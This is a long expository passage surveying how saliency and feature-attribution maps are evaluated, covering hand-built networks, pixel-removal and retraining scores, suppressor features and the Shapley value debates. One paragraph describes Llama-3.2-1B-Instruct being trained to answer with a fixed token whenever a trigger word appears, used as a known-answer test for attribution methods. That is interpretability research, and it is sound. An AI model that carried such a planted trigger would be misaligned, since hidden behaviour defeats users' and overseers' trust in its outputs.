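Because the researchers know everything about the network, they can change one setting and attribute the difference in the score to it. The baseline mattered most for Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Both methods passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark gray (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same. LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into patches. It failed with one segmentation algorithm and passed with two others, but it passed a stricter threshold of 0.6 only with patches from SAM, a modern segmentation model.

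Deep SHAP located the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the score ignored signs. Grad-CAM lost precision because it enlarges a coarse map from a late layer, which blurs the map. It still passed on pixels that favored the predicted class when compared with a smoothed ground truth.

The last source of error is the network's behavior on unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any color outside the design and are connected at random to the rest of the network. They then ranked eight saliency methods with three tests that replace pixels with black and compared the rankings with the one from the known answers:

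| Unpredictable response to new colors | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Absent | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The entries are rank correlations, so 1 would mean the same order. Insertion adds the pixels one after another to a black image, deletion removes them, and Sensitivity-N removes random groups and compares the change in output with their total importance. The figures are rough because there are only eight methods, but all three tests became less reliable when the network responded unpredictably to black pixels.

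### Hand-built and trained networks side by side

A method that fails in AttributionLab does not work for every network, but we can't infer from that failure how often the method fails on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues showed similar-looking behavior in maps of VGG-16 trained on photographs, but they had no known answers to compare those maps with.

Their color detectors also respond to an unusually narrow range of colors. The detector for orange, (255, 127, 0), outputs zero as soon as a pixel's three values are off by a total of 1. On the straight path from the background, (20, 20, 20), to orange, the values change by 235, 107 and 20, a total of 362, so the detector responds only in the last 1/362 of the path. If Integrated Gradients evaluates 50 evenly spaced points, only the endpoint can fall in that range. A trained network would probably respond to similar shades of orange as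 well.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) run the same tests on hand-built and trained networks. Each hand-built network has one simple behavior, such as one feature cancelling another or a yes-or-no feature changing another's weight. The table shows the mean squared error of the maps for these two behaviors, where lower is better.

| Method | Canceling, hand-built | Canceling, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
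|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Only some of the results carry over. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a linear regression, is still the worst in every column. But in the canceling task, Integrated Gradients goes from clearly worse than Shapley value sampling to slightly better, and in the interaction task its score is no longer perfect.

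A single neuron can explain the canceling result. Let the output be ReLU(x − 10c), where c = 1 cancels x. For x = 3 and c = 1, the output is zero, and so is every gradient on the straight path from (0, 0), so Integrated Gradients gives both features zero. Shapley values also use the output for x without c, which is 3, and give 1.5 to x and −1.5 to c. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the canceling over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish.

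The comparison has the same difficulty as the climate benchmark, because the ground truth for the trained networks is taken from the hand-built ones, and the trained networks were not perfect copies, particularly in the canceling task. A larger error after training may therefore mean either that the method did worse or that the network worked differently.

Hand-built networks are more clearly useful for finding software bugs. In a test with features that have no effect on the predicted probabilities, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on the hand-built network and 0.002 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues traced the large error to a bug that tests on trained networks alone would not have revealed: a popular software library applied a normalization step at the wrong point. After they fixed the bug, the error on the hand-built network was zero.

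Lee and colleagues also applied the approach to a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained it to answer with a fixed token whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and measured how much of the importance each method assigned to that word. For a version that responded very reliably, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. For a version that responded less reliably but kept more of its other abilities, the methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.08. The known answer seems to be a good standard only when the model closely follows its intended rule.

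Another option is to intervene on a trained model to measure how much it relies on each feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of steering, or directly changing a feature's activation. With a linear probe, a simple model that makes predictions from these features, SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and about −0.05 with their direction. The probe's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. With a small neural network as the probe, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both had a correlation of 0.28 with size, and neither predicted direction reliably. The agreement on size was weaker when the researchers steered every token instead of only the last one, so the measured agreement also depends on whether the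 intervention covers the same part of the input as the attribution.

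## Removing pixels when the correct map is unknown

The correct map for an ordinary photograph is unknown, but anyone who can run the network can alter the photograph and see how the output changes. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used this to build a score called region perturbation in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. If a map marks the regions the network relies on most, overwriting those regions first should make the output fall quickly. The patch test on VGG-16, in which the two-component estimator did best, was a version of this procedure.

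1. Divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by the importance that the map gives them.
2. Overwrite the highest-ranked region with random pixel values and record the output for the class the network originally predicted.
3. Overwrite the next region, leaving the first one as it is, and continue for 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image.
4. Subtract each output from the original one and average the differences over all steps and images.

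The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If f(x₀) is the original output and f(x_k) the output after k steps, the score for one image and L steps is

AOPC = [(f(x₀) − f(x₀)) + (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L))]/(L + 1).

Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three steps. The differences from the starting output are 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the score, which is their average, is 0.3. If a second map lists the same three regions in the opposite order and the output falls to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, that map's score is 0.2.

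Samek and colleagues compared LRP, DeConvNet and the size of the gradient on 5,040 images from each of three data sets. LRP scored highest on all three, and DeConvNet came second. They used the same network for two sets of scene photographs. The gradient beat a random order, at least at first, on the set that the network's training images came from, but did worse than a random order on the other set, SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's derivatives are unreliable on photographs unlike its training images. All methods were closer to the random order on scenes than on ImageNet objects, probably because a cluttered scene contains evidence for its class almost everywhere.

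### Deletion and insertion

Many later studies use two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the most important to the least important, and insertion adds the original pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image. Each score is the network's average confidence along the way, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a model's original confidence on an image with four regions is 0.9. If its confidence is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after each deletion, the deletion score is the average, 0.25. If its confidence is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 after each insertion, the insertion score is the average, 0.73.

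Inserting the top region into a blank image produces the same picture as deleting the other three. Insertion over the whole image is therefore the same as deletion that starts with the least important pixels, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map with the values 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same score as one with 0.51 and 0.49.

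### Unfamiliar pictures and the choice of replacement

When pixels are removed, a network's confidence may fall because it has lost information, or only because it has never seen pictures with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new network trained on altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information the first network needed was still in the pictures, although that network could not use it.

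Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by deleting at most 15% of the pixels. Something still has to replace the deleted pixels. A constant color does not change pixels that already have that color. Random values destroy more information but add sharp contrasts that real photographs lack. A blurred copy avoids these contrasts but may leave the object recognizable.

Gevaert and colleagues measured how well scores on ImageNet agree when pixels are replaced in different ways. The rank correlation between constant and random replacement was 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion. The correlation between constant and blurred replacement was 0.87 for deletion and 0.89 for insertion. They conclude that different versions of one score are largely redundant, which is reasonable for deletion but too strong for insertion with random values.

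Results also depend on the size of the regions removed. A method that finds a few pixels to which the network is unusually sensitive can do well on a test that removes single pixels and badly on one that removes whole segments. Gevaert and colleagues found that the two tests agreed more closely on small images, where a segment contains only a few pixels.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes a map for every training and test image with the original network. It then replaces a fixed share of each image's highest-ranked pixels with the average color, trains a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They repeated the training five times for each setting.

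The table shows the accuracy, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of objects (ImageNet), dishes (Food-101) and birds (Birdsnap). SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
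| Sobel edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided BackProp | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Three popular methods did worse than a random order. Without retraining they had seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly.

The signs of the map values explain part of this result. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive value to the most negative, so the 10% they kept were the most negative, which may influence the network's output as much as the most positive. For example, after they removed 90% of the pixels using ordinary SmoothGrad's ranking, the bird network still reached 65.0% accuracy, almost as high as on intact photographs. When they squared the values before ranking, which removes the sign, the three methods did slightly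 better than random. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ranking by signed values than against the methods themselves.

Retraining also changes what the score measures. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because the new network can use features that the original one ignored, so the score reflects information in the data rather than the original model. They add that the removed pixels may still be informative. If a map marks a bird exactly, replacing those pixels with gray leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to recognize the outline.

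Redundant features cause a similar difficulty. If two features carry the same information, removing one doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove increasing shares of the pixels and look for the point where accuracy drops.

### Why blurred maps score well

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered over the image. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that this difference alone can have a large effect on the retrained network's accuracy. A network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbors, but not if they are missing too. The paper compares two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs without using a model, either picking pixels at random or removing a single random rectangle. With half the image removed, a retrained network reached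 71.0% accuracy when the pixels were picked at random and 28.2% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

They then blurred saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it cannot add information about what the model does. Lower accuracy after retraining counts as an improvement, and blurring lowered the average accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets, nine maps and three shares of removed pixels. Replacing each map value with the largest one nearby lowered it in 74. Even without blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. *Remove and Debias* (ROAD), a variant that fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, had the same bias. The two changes improved its results in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

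An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing the paper's own maps raised their ROAR performance to about the level of Grad-CAM, whose maps are naturally smooth.

Song and colleagues also give an example in which a map without any information about the model gets the better ROAR score. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips, and let the label be x₁. One map marks x₁ or x₂ depending on the model, so the label can still be read from the remaining feature in half of the cases. A second map marks x₁ for every model and scores better, because removing x₁ always removes the information about the label.

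This does not prove that blurring makes maps worse. If a raw map marks the right region with scattered, noisy values, blurring may make the region easier to see. But a better score is not evidence that a map contains more information about the model. Hooker and colleagues compared SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad with random pixels, but a random rectangle, which they did not include, would have been a fairer control.

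### Removing one of two microphones

In the two-microphone example, x₁ = y + e, x₂ = e and the output is x₁ − x₂ = y. This example shows what removal measures when the signal's location is known.

If we replace x₂ with its mean, zero, the output changes from y to y + e. The change is e, whose mean square is 1. If we replace x₁ instead, the output becomes −e. The change is −(y + e), whose mean square is 2. As with the permutation methods, the second microphone gets half as much importance as the first.

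A mean value may be unrealistic, since the two microphones normally record the same hum. We can instead replace each feature with the best guess from the other. The best guess for x₂ is x₁/2, which gives an output of (y + e)/2 and a mean squared change of 0.5. The best guess for x₁ is x₂, which gives an output of zero and a mean squared change of 1.

Retraining gives the same ratio. The best new model without x₂ is x₁/2, which explains half of the variance of y, while the best one without x₁ explains none of it.

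| How a feature is removed | Measure | Losing x₁ | Losing x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with the mean | mean squared change in output | 2 | 1 |
| Replacement with the best guess | mean squared change in output | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retraining without it | loss of explained variance | 1 | 0.5 |

A louder hum makes the suppressor look even more important. If the hum is ten times as strong as the voice, x₁ alone explains only 1/101 of the variance of y. Removing x₂ and retraining the model then lowers the fraction of variance explained by 0.99, almost as much as removing x₁ does, although x₂ alone still explains nothing.

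If the goal is to learn what the original model uses, it is correct to call x₂ important. This defense is weaker with retraining, because retraining produces a different model, whose weight on x₁ is 1/2 instead of 1. If the goal is to find the voice, all three procedures give a false positive.

The order of removal also matters. All three procedures favor a map that ranks x₁ first, as the pattern does. Once x₁ is gone, removing x₂ earns no further credit under retraining, because there is no voice left to clean up. But suppose a third microphone records unrelated noise and has a weight of zero. A map that doesn't rank x₁ first scores better if it starts with x₂ than if it starts with the third microphone, although neither contains the voice. In an image whose signal covers many pixels, removing suppressors can earn credit as long as some of those pixels remain.

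The example also shows why region size matters. If one region covers both microphones, replacing it with the mean changes the output from y to zero, a mean squared change of 1. Removing x₁ alone causes a larger change because the hum then reaches the output.

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data that contain possible suppressors, but the effect hardly shows there. Their inputs have 16 features:

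x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is whether z is positive. The vector a is non-zero only in the first four features, while the distractor dη enters all 16. The researchers deliberately removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative features.

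This happens because the 12 features are dispensable, not because retraining ignores suppressors. A new model can use the four informative features to cancel the distractor in one another, so for typical values of a and d, losing the other 12 lowers the best possible accuracy only from about 85% to about 83%. With a single informative feature, as in the microphone example, a model has no such substitute for the suppressor.

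### How far the scores agree

Gevaert and colleagues applied a wide range of scores to 14 saliency methods on eight data sets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The scores included deletion and insertion (along with versions that remove whole segments), Sensitivity-n, and a test of whether the map marks a patch pasted into the image to fool the network. Most pairs of different scores had fairly low correlations.

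The winner therefore depends on the score. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat Deep SHAP on most of the selected scores. Deep SHAP clearly won when the test removed segments and when it counted how many pixels had to be removed before the prediction changed. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that much of this difference arises because Grad-CAM marks broad areas while Deep SHAP marks fine detail.

Which method scores best also depends on the data. Deep SHAP, a slower relative of DeepLIFT, beat it on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most scores but lost to it on most handwritten digits. Many scores did not rank the methods consistently from one image to the next. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a small pilot study for each application, then keeping the scores that give consistent rankings and dropping redundant ones.

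That procedure finds stable scores, but a stable score can be wrong in the same way on every image. Testing which scores to trust requires images whose correct map is known.

### Checking the scores against a known map

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, made images by placing filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in color, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so the background does not predict the class. Two classic convolutional networks and two networks with more recent designs classified about 99% of the test images correctly.

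The researchers ran ten saliency methods on each network and measured the cosine similarity between each map and the true outline or area of the shape. They then computed how strongly several scores that need no correct map correlate with this similarity:

- **Average Drop** multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. A low value is good.
- **ROAD** removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels. At each level, it subtracts the confidence after removing the most important pixels from the confidence after removing the least important ones.
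- **ADCC** combines Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the share of the image that the map marks, and coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked image.
- **ARCC**, the researchers' own score, replaces Average Drop in this combination with ROAD.

ARCC correlated most strongly with the true similarity, and Average Drop correlated least. The researchers repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. ARCC and ROAD were about equal there, and Average Drop again had the lowest correlation.

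Average Drop is easy to fool, because a map that marks everything leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score. ADCC was meant to prevent this, but a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere defeats it. Such a map only dims the picture. Suppose the network loses 10% of its confidence, so that this part of the score is 0.9. The map marks half the image, which gives 0.5 for compactness, and a method that always returns this map has a coherency of 1. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three:

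3/(1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.73

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this map scored about as well as real saliency maps on both Average Drop and ADCC. It scored low on ROAD because its pixel order is nearly arbitrary, and a low value in one component lowers the harmonic mean in ARCC.

ROAD ignores the sizes of the map's values. When the researchers raised every value in one map to the power 1/8, which makes weak areas look almost as important as strong ones, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

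This is good evidence against Average Drop, which failed on both data sets for a clear reason. The evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD is weaker. ARCC gives compact maps higher scores, and the correct maps in the shape images are compact, so part of its advantage may come from the data. On FunnyBirds, where the advantage disappeared, the reference score is partly based on removing parts of the bird, which may help any removal score.

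The earlier objection that a network may use only part of a shape also applies to the correct map here. Domeniconi and colleagues count all importance on the background as an error because the background does not predict the class. But a network can use features that do not predict the class, as the microphone example shows, so the study cannot settle how a score should treat suppressors.

### What recent papers report

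A deletion score of 0.25 means little by itself, because the model's confidence falls faster on some images than on others, whatever the order of removal. To correct for this, researchers have usually subtracted the score of a random map. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, instead subtract the score of the same map with its ranking reversed. For example, if two maps of different images both have an insertion score of 0.6, and their reversed versions score 0.2 and 0.6, the differences are 0.4 and 0, so the second map's ranking is no better than its reverse.

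To test this, they took a data set with ten features and scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings for each of five inputs. The difference from the reversed ranking put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original score. Subtracting random maps instead took more than six maps per input to reach the same agreement. On ImageNet, the researchers also used a reliability measure that is high when a score stays stable under small disturbances but reacts to destructive ones. This measure rose from 0.634 with a random map to 0.849 with the reversed one. The method makes an existing score easier to interpret but keeps that score's faults, including its treatment of unfamiliar pictures.

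Some papers already report nearly the same quantity. Since insertion is deletion in reverse, the insertion score minus the deletion score is the gap between the scores of a ranking and its reverse. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, report this difference along with the separate scores. They also train a network, AHA, to produce maps that score well on both.

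The table shows some of their results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, mean-colored and blurred replacements. The classifier is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. TIS and ViT-CX estimate importance by removing or altering patches, and MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop, % (lower is better) |
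|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, with three steps of tuning per image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 |

MDA beats ViT-CX on deletion and insertion but loses almost four times as much confidence on Average Drop. Average Drop agreed poorly with the correct maps in the shape images, so deletion and insertion probably deserve more weight. But AHA and MDA both optimize deletion and insertion directly, which partly explains their good results on those measures. Schinagl and colleagues therefore add further tests, including ROAD and a comparison with outlines of the objects.

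Their training procedure also shows how one could exploit the scores. They warn that a network trained to rank single pixels could learn to target weaknesses of the classifier instead of finding the evidence. To prevent this, they rank larger regions of varying size and penalize isolated peaks in the map. Both steps favor smooth, compact maps, which also did well in the experiments of Song and colleagues. The main comparison includes no random map, edge filter or blurred version of a competing method, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from smoothness.

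Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxies for explanation quality and depend on the replacement image. Averaging over three replacements reduces the dependence on any one of them but can hide changes in the ranking from one replacement to another, so they also publish the results for each. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that a saliency map has meaning only under stated assumptions, including what it means for a feature to be absent, and propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use such maps.

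## What the tests share and where they differ

Every test replaces the missing correct map with something that researchers can build or measure. The table shows the replacement that each of the main tests uses.

| Test | What counts as correct | What lowers the score | What the tester needs | Usable on real data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlation (ρ) | A residual that cannot predict the neuron's output | Signal left in the residual | The weights and many inputs | Yes |
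| Planted patterns and shapes | The pixels that contain the signal | Importance elsewhere, including on suppressors; in some scores, omissions | Control over the data | No |
| Watermark comparison | Importance that depends on what the watermark meant in training | Similar importance after different training | Several models trained on controlled data | Only with an added watermark |
| Known contributions | What each feature adds to a known function | Wrong signs and relative sizes | The function, and a network that has learned it | No |
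| Reassigned labels | The region that the network has to use | Importance elsewhere | Control over the labels | Real photographs, artificial labels |
| Hand-built networks | What the weights compute | Any departure from that computation | Every weight and its role | No |
| Pixel removal | The order that changes the output fastest | Ranking influential regions too low | Access to the model, and a replacement for the removed pixels | Yes |
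| Removal and retraining | The order that makes new models least accurate | Leaving informative pixels in place | Labels, and time to train many models | Yes |
| Weight randomization | A map that changes with the weights | A map that stays the same | Access to the weights | Yes |

Only four of these tests work on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels, and none of the four can confirm that a map shows the signal.

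The tests mostly agree about a feature when it predicts the label and the model uses it, or when neither is true. They can disagree when only one is true. A suppressor changes the model's output but does not predict the label by itself. A redundant feature predicts the label, but the model does not use it because another feature carries the same information.

The tests can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. In the two-microphone example, x₁ = y + e, x₂ = e and the model outputs x₁ − x₂. A planted-pattern test counts only the first microphone as correct, so if signs are ignored, the map (1, 0) has an AUROC of 1 and the map (1, −1) has 0.5. Zhang and colleagues judge maps by what a hand-built network computes, so they would count both microphones as correct. Their F1 score, also ignoring signs, would be 0.67 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, −1).

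Another check, which Sarpong and Commey call functional faithfulness, is whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Scores that differ from the true attribution can also pass this check. On the input (3, 2), the SHAP scores (3, −2) and the true attribution (1, 0) both add up to the correct output, 1.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues think that marking a suppressor is an error for most of the purposes people have in mind. They base this on the statistical association property: if a method gives a feature significant non-zero importance, that feature must be statistically associated with the target. In symbols,

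feature j is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent.

The property requires every feature a method marks as important to be associated with the target, but the method may leave out some associated features. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and many other popular methods lack this property. Haufe and colleagues argue that people still rely on it when they use maps to debug models, make discoveries or choose interventions.

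In debugging, a doctor or developer checks the marked features against what experts know and distrusts the model if they don't match. But a good model can put weight on a feature that no expert would connect with the disease, such as age in the blood-pressure example. A weight on a protected attribute is just as ambiguous. A hiring model may use an applicant's sex to predict performance, or to subtract a sex difference from another feature, such as a test score, so that its output no longer depends on sex. In the second case, deleting the attribute would make the output depend on sex again.

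Similarly, Clark and colleagues describe how, when a watermark overlaps an object, an optimal model might use information about the watermark to remove it from the object. Forcing such a model to ignore the watermark would fix nothing and reduce its accuracy. In the microphone example, ignoring the second microphone lowers the explained variance of the voice from 100% to 50%.

A geneticist looking for unknown causes of a disease wants to find genes related to it. If a method also marks unrelated genes, its marks are a poor reason to run expensive follow-up experiments.

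Haufe and colleagues illustrate interventions with a bank that advises loan applicants and an intensive care unit that looks for treatments. People usually expect the recommended change to affect the outcome as well as the model's prediction, but changing a suppressor will not affect the outcome. Association with the outcome is not enough either, because a symptom is associated with the disease that causes it, yet treating the symptom may not affect the disease.

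The argument is convincing for discovery, where the reader wants to learn about the disease rather than the model. It is weaker for debugging. If someone moves the second microphone closer to the source of the hum, so that it records 2e, the model's output becomes (y + e) − 2e = y − e, and half of its variance is hum. A model that had never used the second microphone would be unaffected. An engineer who wants to find such weak points in advance needs a map that marks the second microphone, but a map with the association property cannot mark it. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge a related case, in which a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses.

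### What it means to use a feature

No published reply seems to address their article directly. The clearest statement of the opposing view is older and comes from a dispute over Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output. They ask how changing an input affects the output, and deliberately leave aside what causes what in the outside world. On this view, the second microphone is important because changing its recording changes the output.

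Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a feature of the real object and the number fed into the model. This distinction explains much of the disagreement. Turning off the hum in the room removes it from both recordings, and the output is still y. If the hum continues but only the second recording is replaced with silence, the output becomes y + e. Haufe and colleagues mean the first kind of change when they call the model in such an example invariant to the suppressor and question whether it makes sense to say that the model uses it. Janzing and colleagues mean the second kind.

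Like removal tests, the second kind of change has the drawback of creating inputs that never occur in the training data, such as hum in one microphone and silence in the other. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that models fitted to the same data, with similarly good test results, disagree about such inputs. They accept that unfamiliar inputs are useful for debugging and checking robustness, but they think that for most other purposes people want to know how the model behaves on inputs it is qualified to handle.

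Freiesleben and König also argue that an explanation method cannot be wrong, because it only describes some formal property, and that the difficulty lies in interpreting the result. They were writing about attacks that manipulate SHAP and LIME, but the reasoning also applies to suppressors. The weight of −1 on the second microphone correctly describes the model, and an error arises only when a reader takes it to show where the voice is.

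Janzing and colleagues apply the same principle to redundant features. In their example, two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model simply outputs the first. One way to compute Shapley values is to fill in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. If both features are 1, the expected output is 1/2 when neither is known and 1 when either is known, so the second feature gets

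½[(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = ¼,

although the model never looks at it. Janzing and colleagues call this a flaw. They fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which gives the second feature a score of zero.

### Loans and genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that both ways of filling in features are legitimate and the choice depends on the purpose. They call Shapley values "observational" if the fill-in respects the correlations between features and "interventional" if it ignores them. Interventional values are true to the model, and observational values are true to the data.

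Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the model with a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what would have changed this model's decision. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending website to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one type of Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

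That result was guaranteed, whatever the data. The log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly the feature's interventional Shapley value, and no other ranking can do better. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition without testing it. The features also included age, which an applicant cannot change. Freiesleben and König use age to show that even "explaining a decision" covers several purposes. Knowing that age mattered is useless as advice on how to get a loan, but it may be a very good reason to contest the refusal.

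An applicant who follows the advice and gets the loan has changed the model's output, but the bank wants to know whether the applicant has become more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues warn that such advice applies only to the model's output and that applying it to the outcome itself would be irresponsible.

Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the data with an example from cancer biology, where researchers want to know which genes determine a patient's response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukemia and simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. When several genes are strongly correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Observational values spread the credit over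 the correlated genes, and the resulting ranking contained more of the 40 true genes at every list length.

Changing the penalty had a similar effect. The elastic net, which tends to keep correlated features together, spreads the weights over them during training. Its interventional values also recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's. Fitting it took seconds, while computing the observational values took six hours on a laptop. For discovery, choosing a suitable model can work as well as choosing a suitable attribution method.

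Marking an unused feature can also be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from four features in a health survey, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The observational values still gave BMI some importance because it is correlated with the features the model used. If the omitted feature had been race, this would have been a warning that the model might be reconstructing race from the other features.

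Chen and colleagues don't discuss suppressors, and the distinction between model and data doesn't resolve the dispute over them. For the input (3, 2), the interventional values of the two microphones are 3 and −2, and the observational values are 1.25 and −0.25. The observational values are closer to the location of the voice, but they still lack the association property.

The phrase "true to the data" has since acquired another meaning. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a network to estimate Shapley values from a model's inputs and outputs when nobody can query the model. Models with the same outputs can have different Shapley values, so Fonseca and Stoyanovich argue that being true to the data is the only coherent aim in this situation. But their network learns a kind of average over the models in its simulated training data. If most models of a data set would use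 a suppressor, that average will probably give it importance too.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, see a general problem behind such disputes. They compare an attribution with a p-value because both summarize something complicated and mean little without a clear question. When several definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, mathematicians had good reason to think they captured the same idea. Attribution methods give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same "importance". The same could be said of the scores, since Gevaert and colleagues found fairly low correlations between most of them.

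Haufe and colleagues largely agree. They want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, and they say that no single map can serve a regulator, a physician and a developer. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. It is about whether the purposes that Haufe and colleagues list require association with the target.

### Information that exists only in combinations

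The association property has a weakness even when the aim is to learn about the data. In the XOR task, where y = x₁x₂ and each feature is −1 or 1 at random, a method that satisfies the property cannot mark either feature, although the two together determine the label.

The XOR images of XAI-TRIS have the same structure, with a T and an L in place of the two features, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Taken literally, the rule would make every marked pixel a false positive. The benchmark avoids this by defining the correct pixels as those under the two shapes the researchers placed in each image. PatternLocal, which Haufe and colleagues list among the methods that have the property under certain conditions, did well on these images by marking pixels that the literal rule excludes.

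The rule could be changed to test each feature given the values of the others. It would then count the T, because a bright T predicts the label perfectly among images with a bright L, but it would also readmit suppressors. When the first microphone reads 3, the voice is y = 3 − e, so the hum in the second microphone predicts the voice perfectly.

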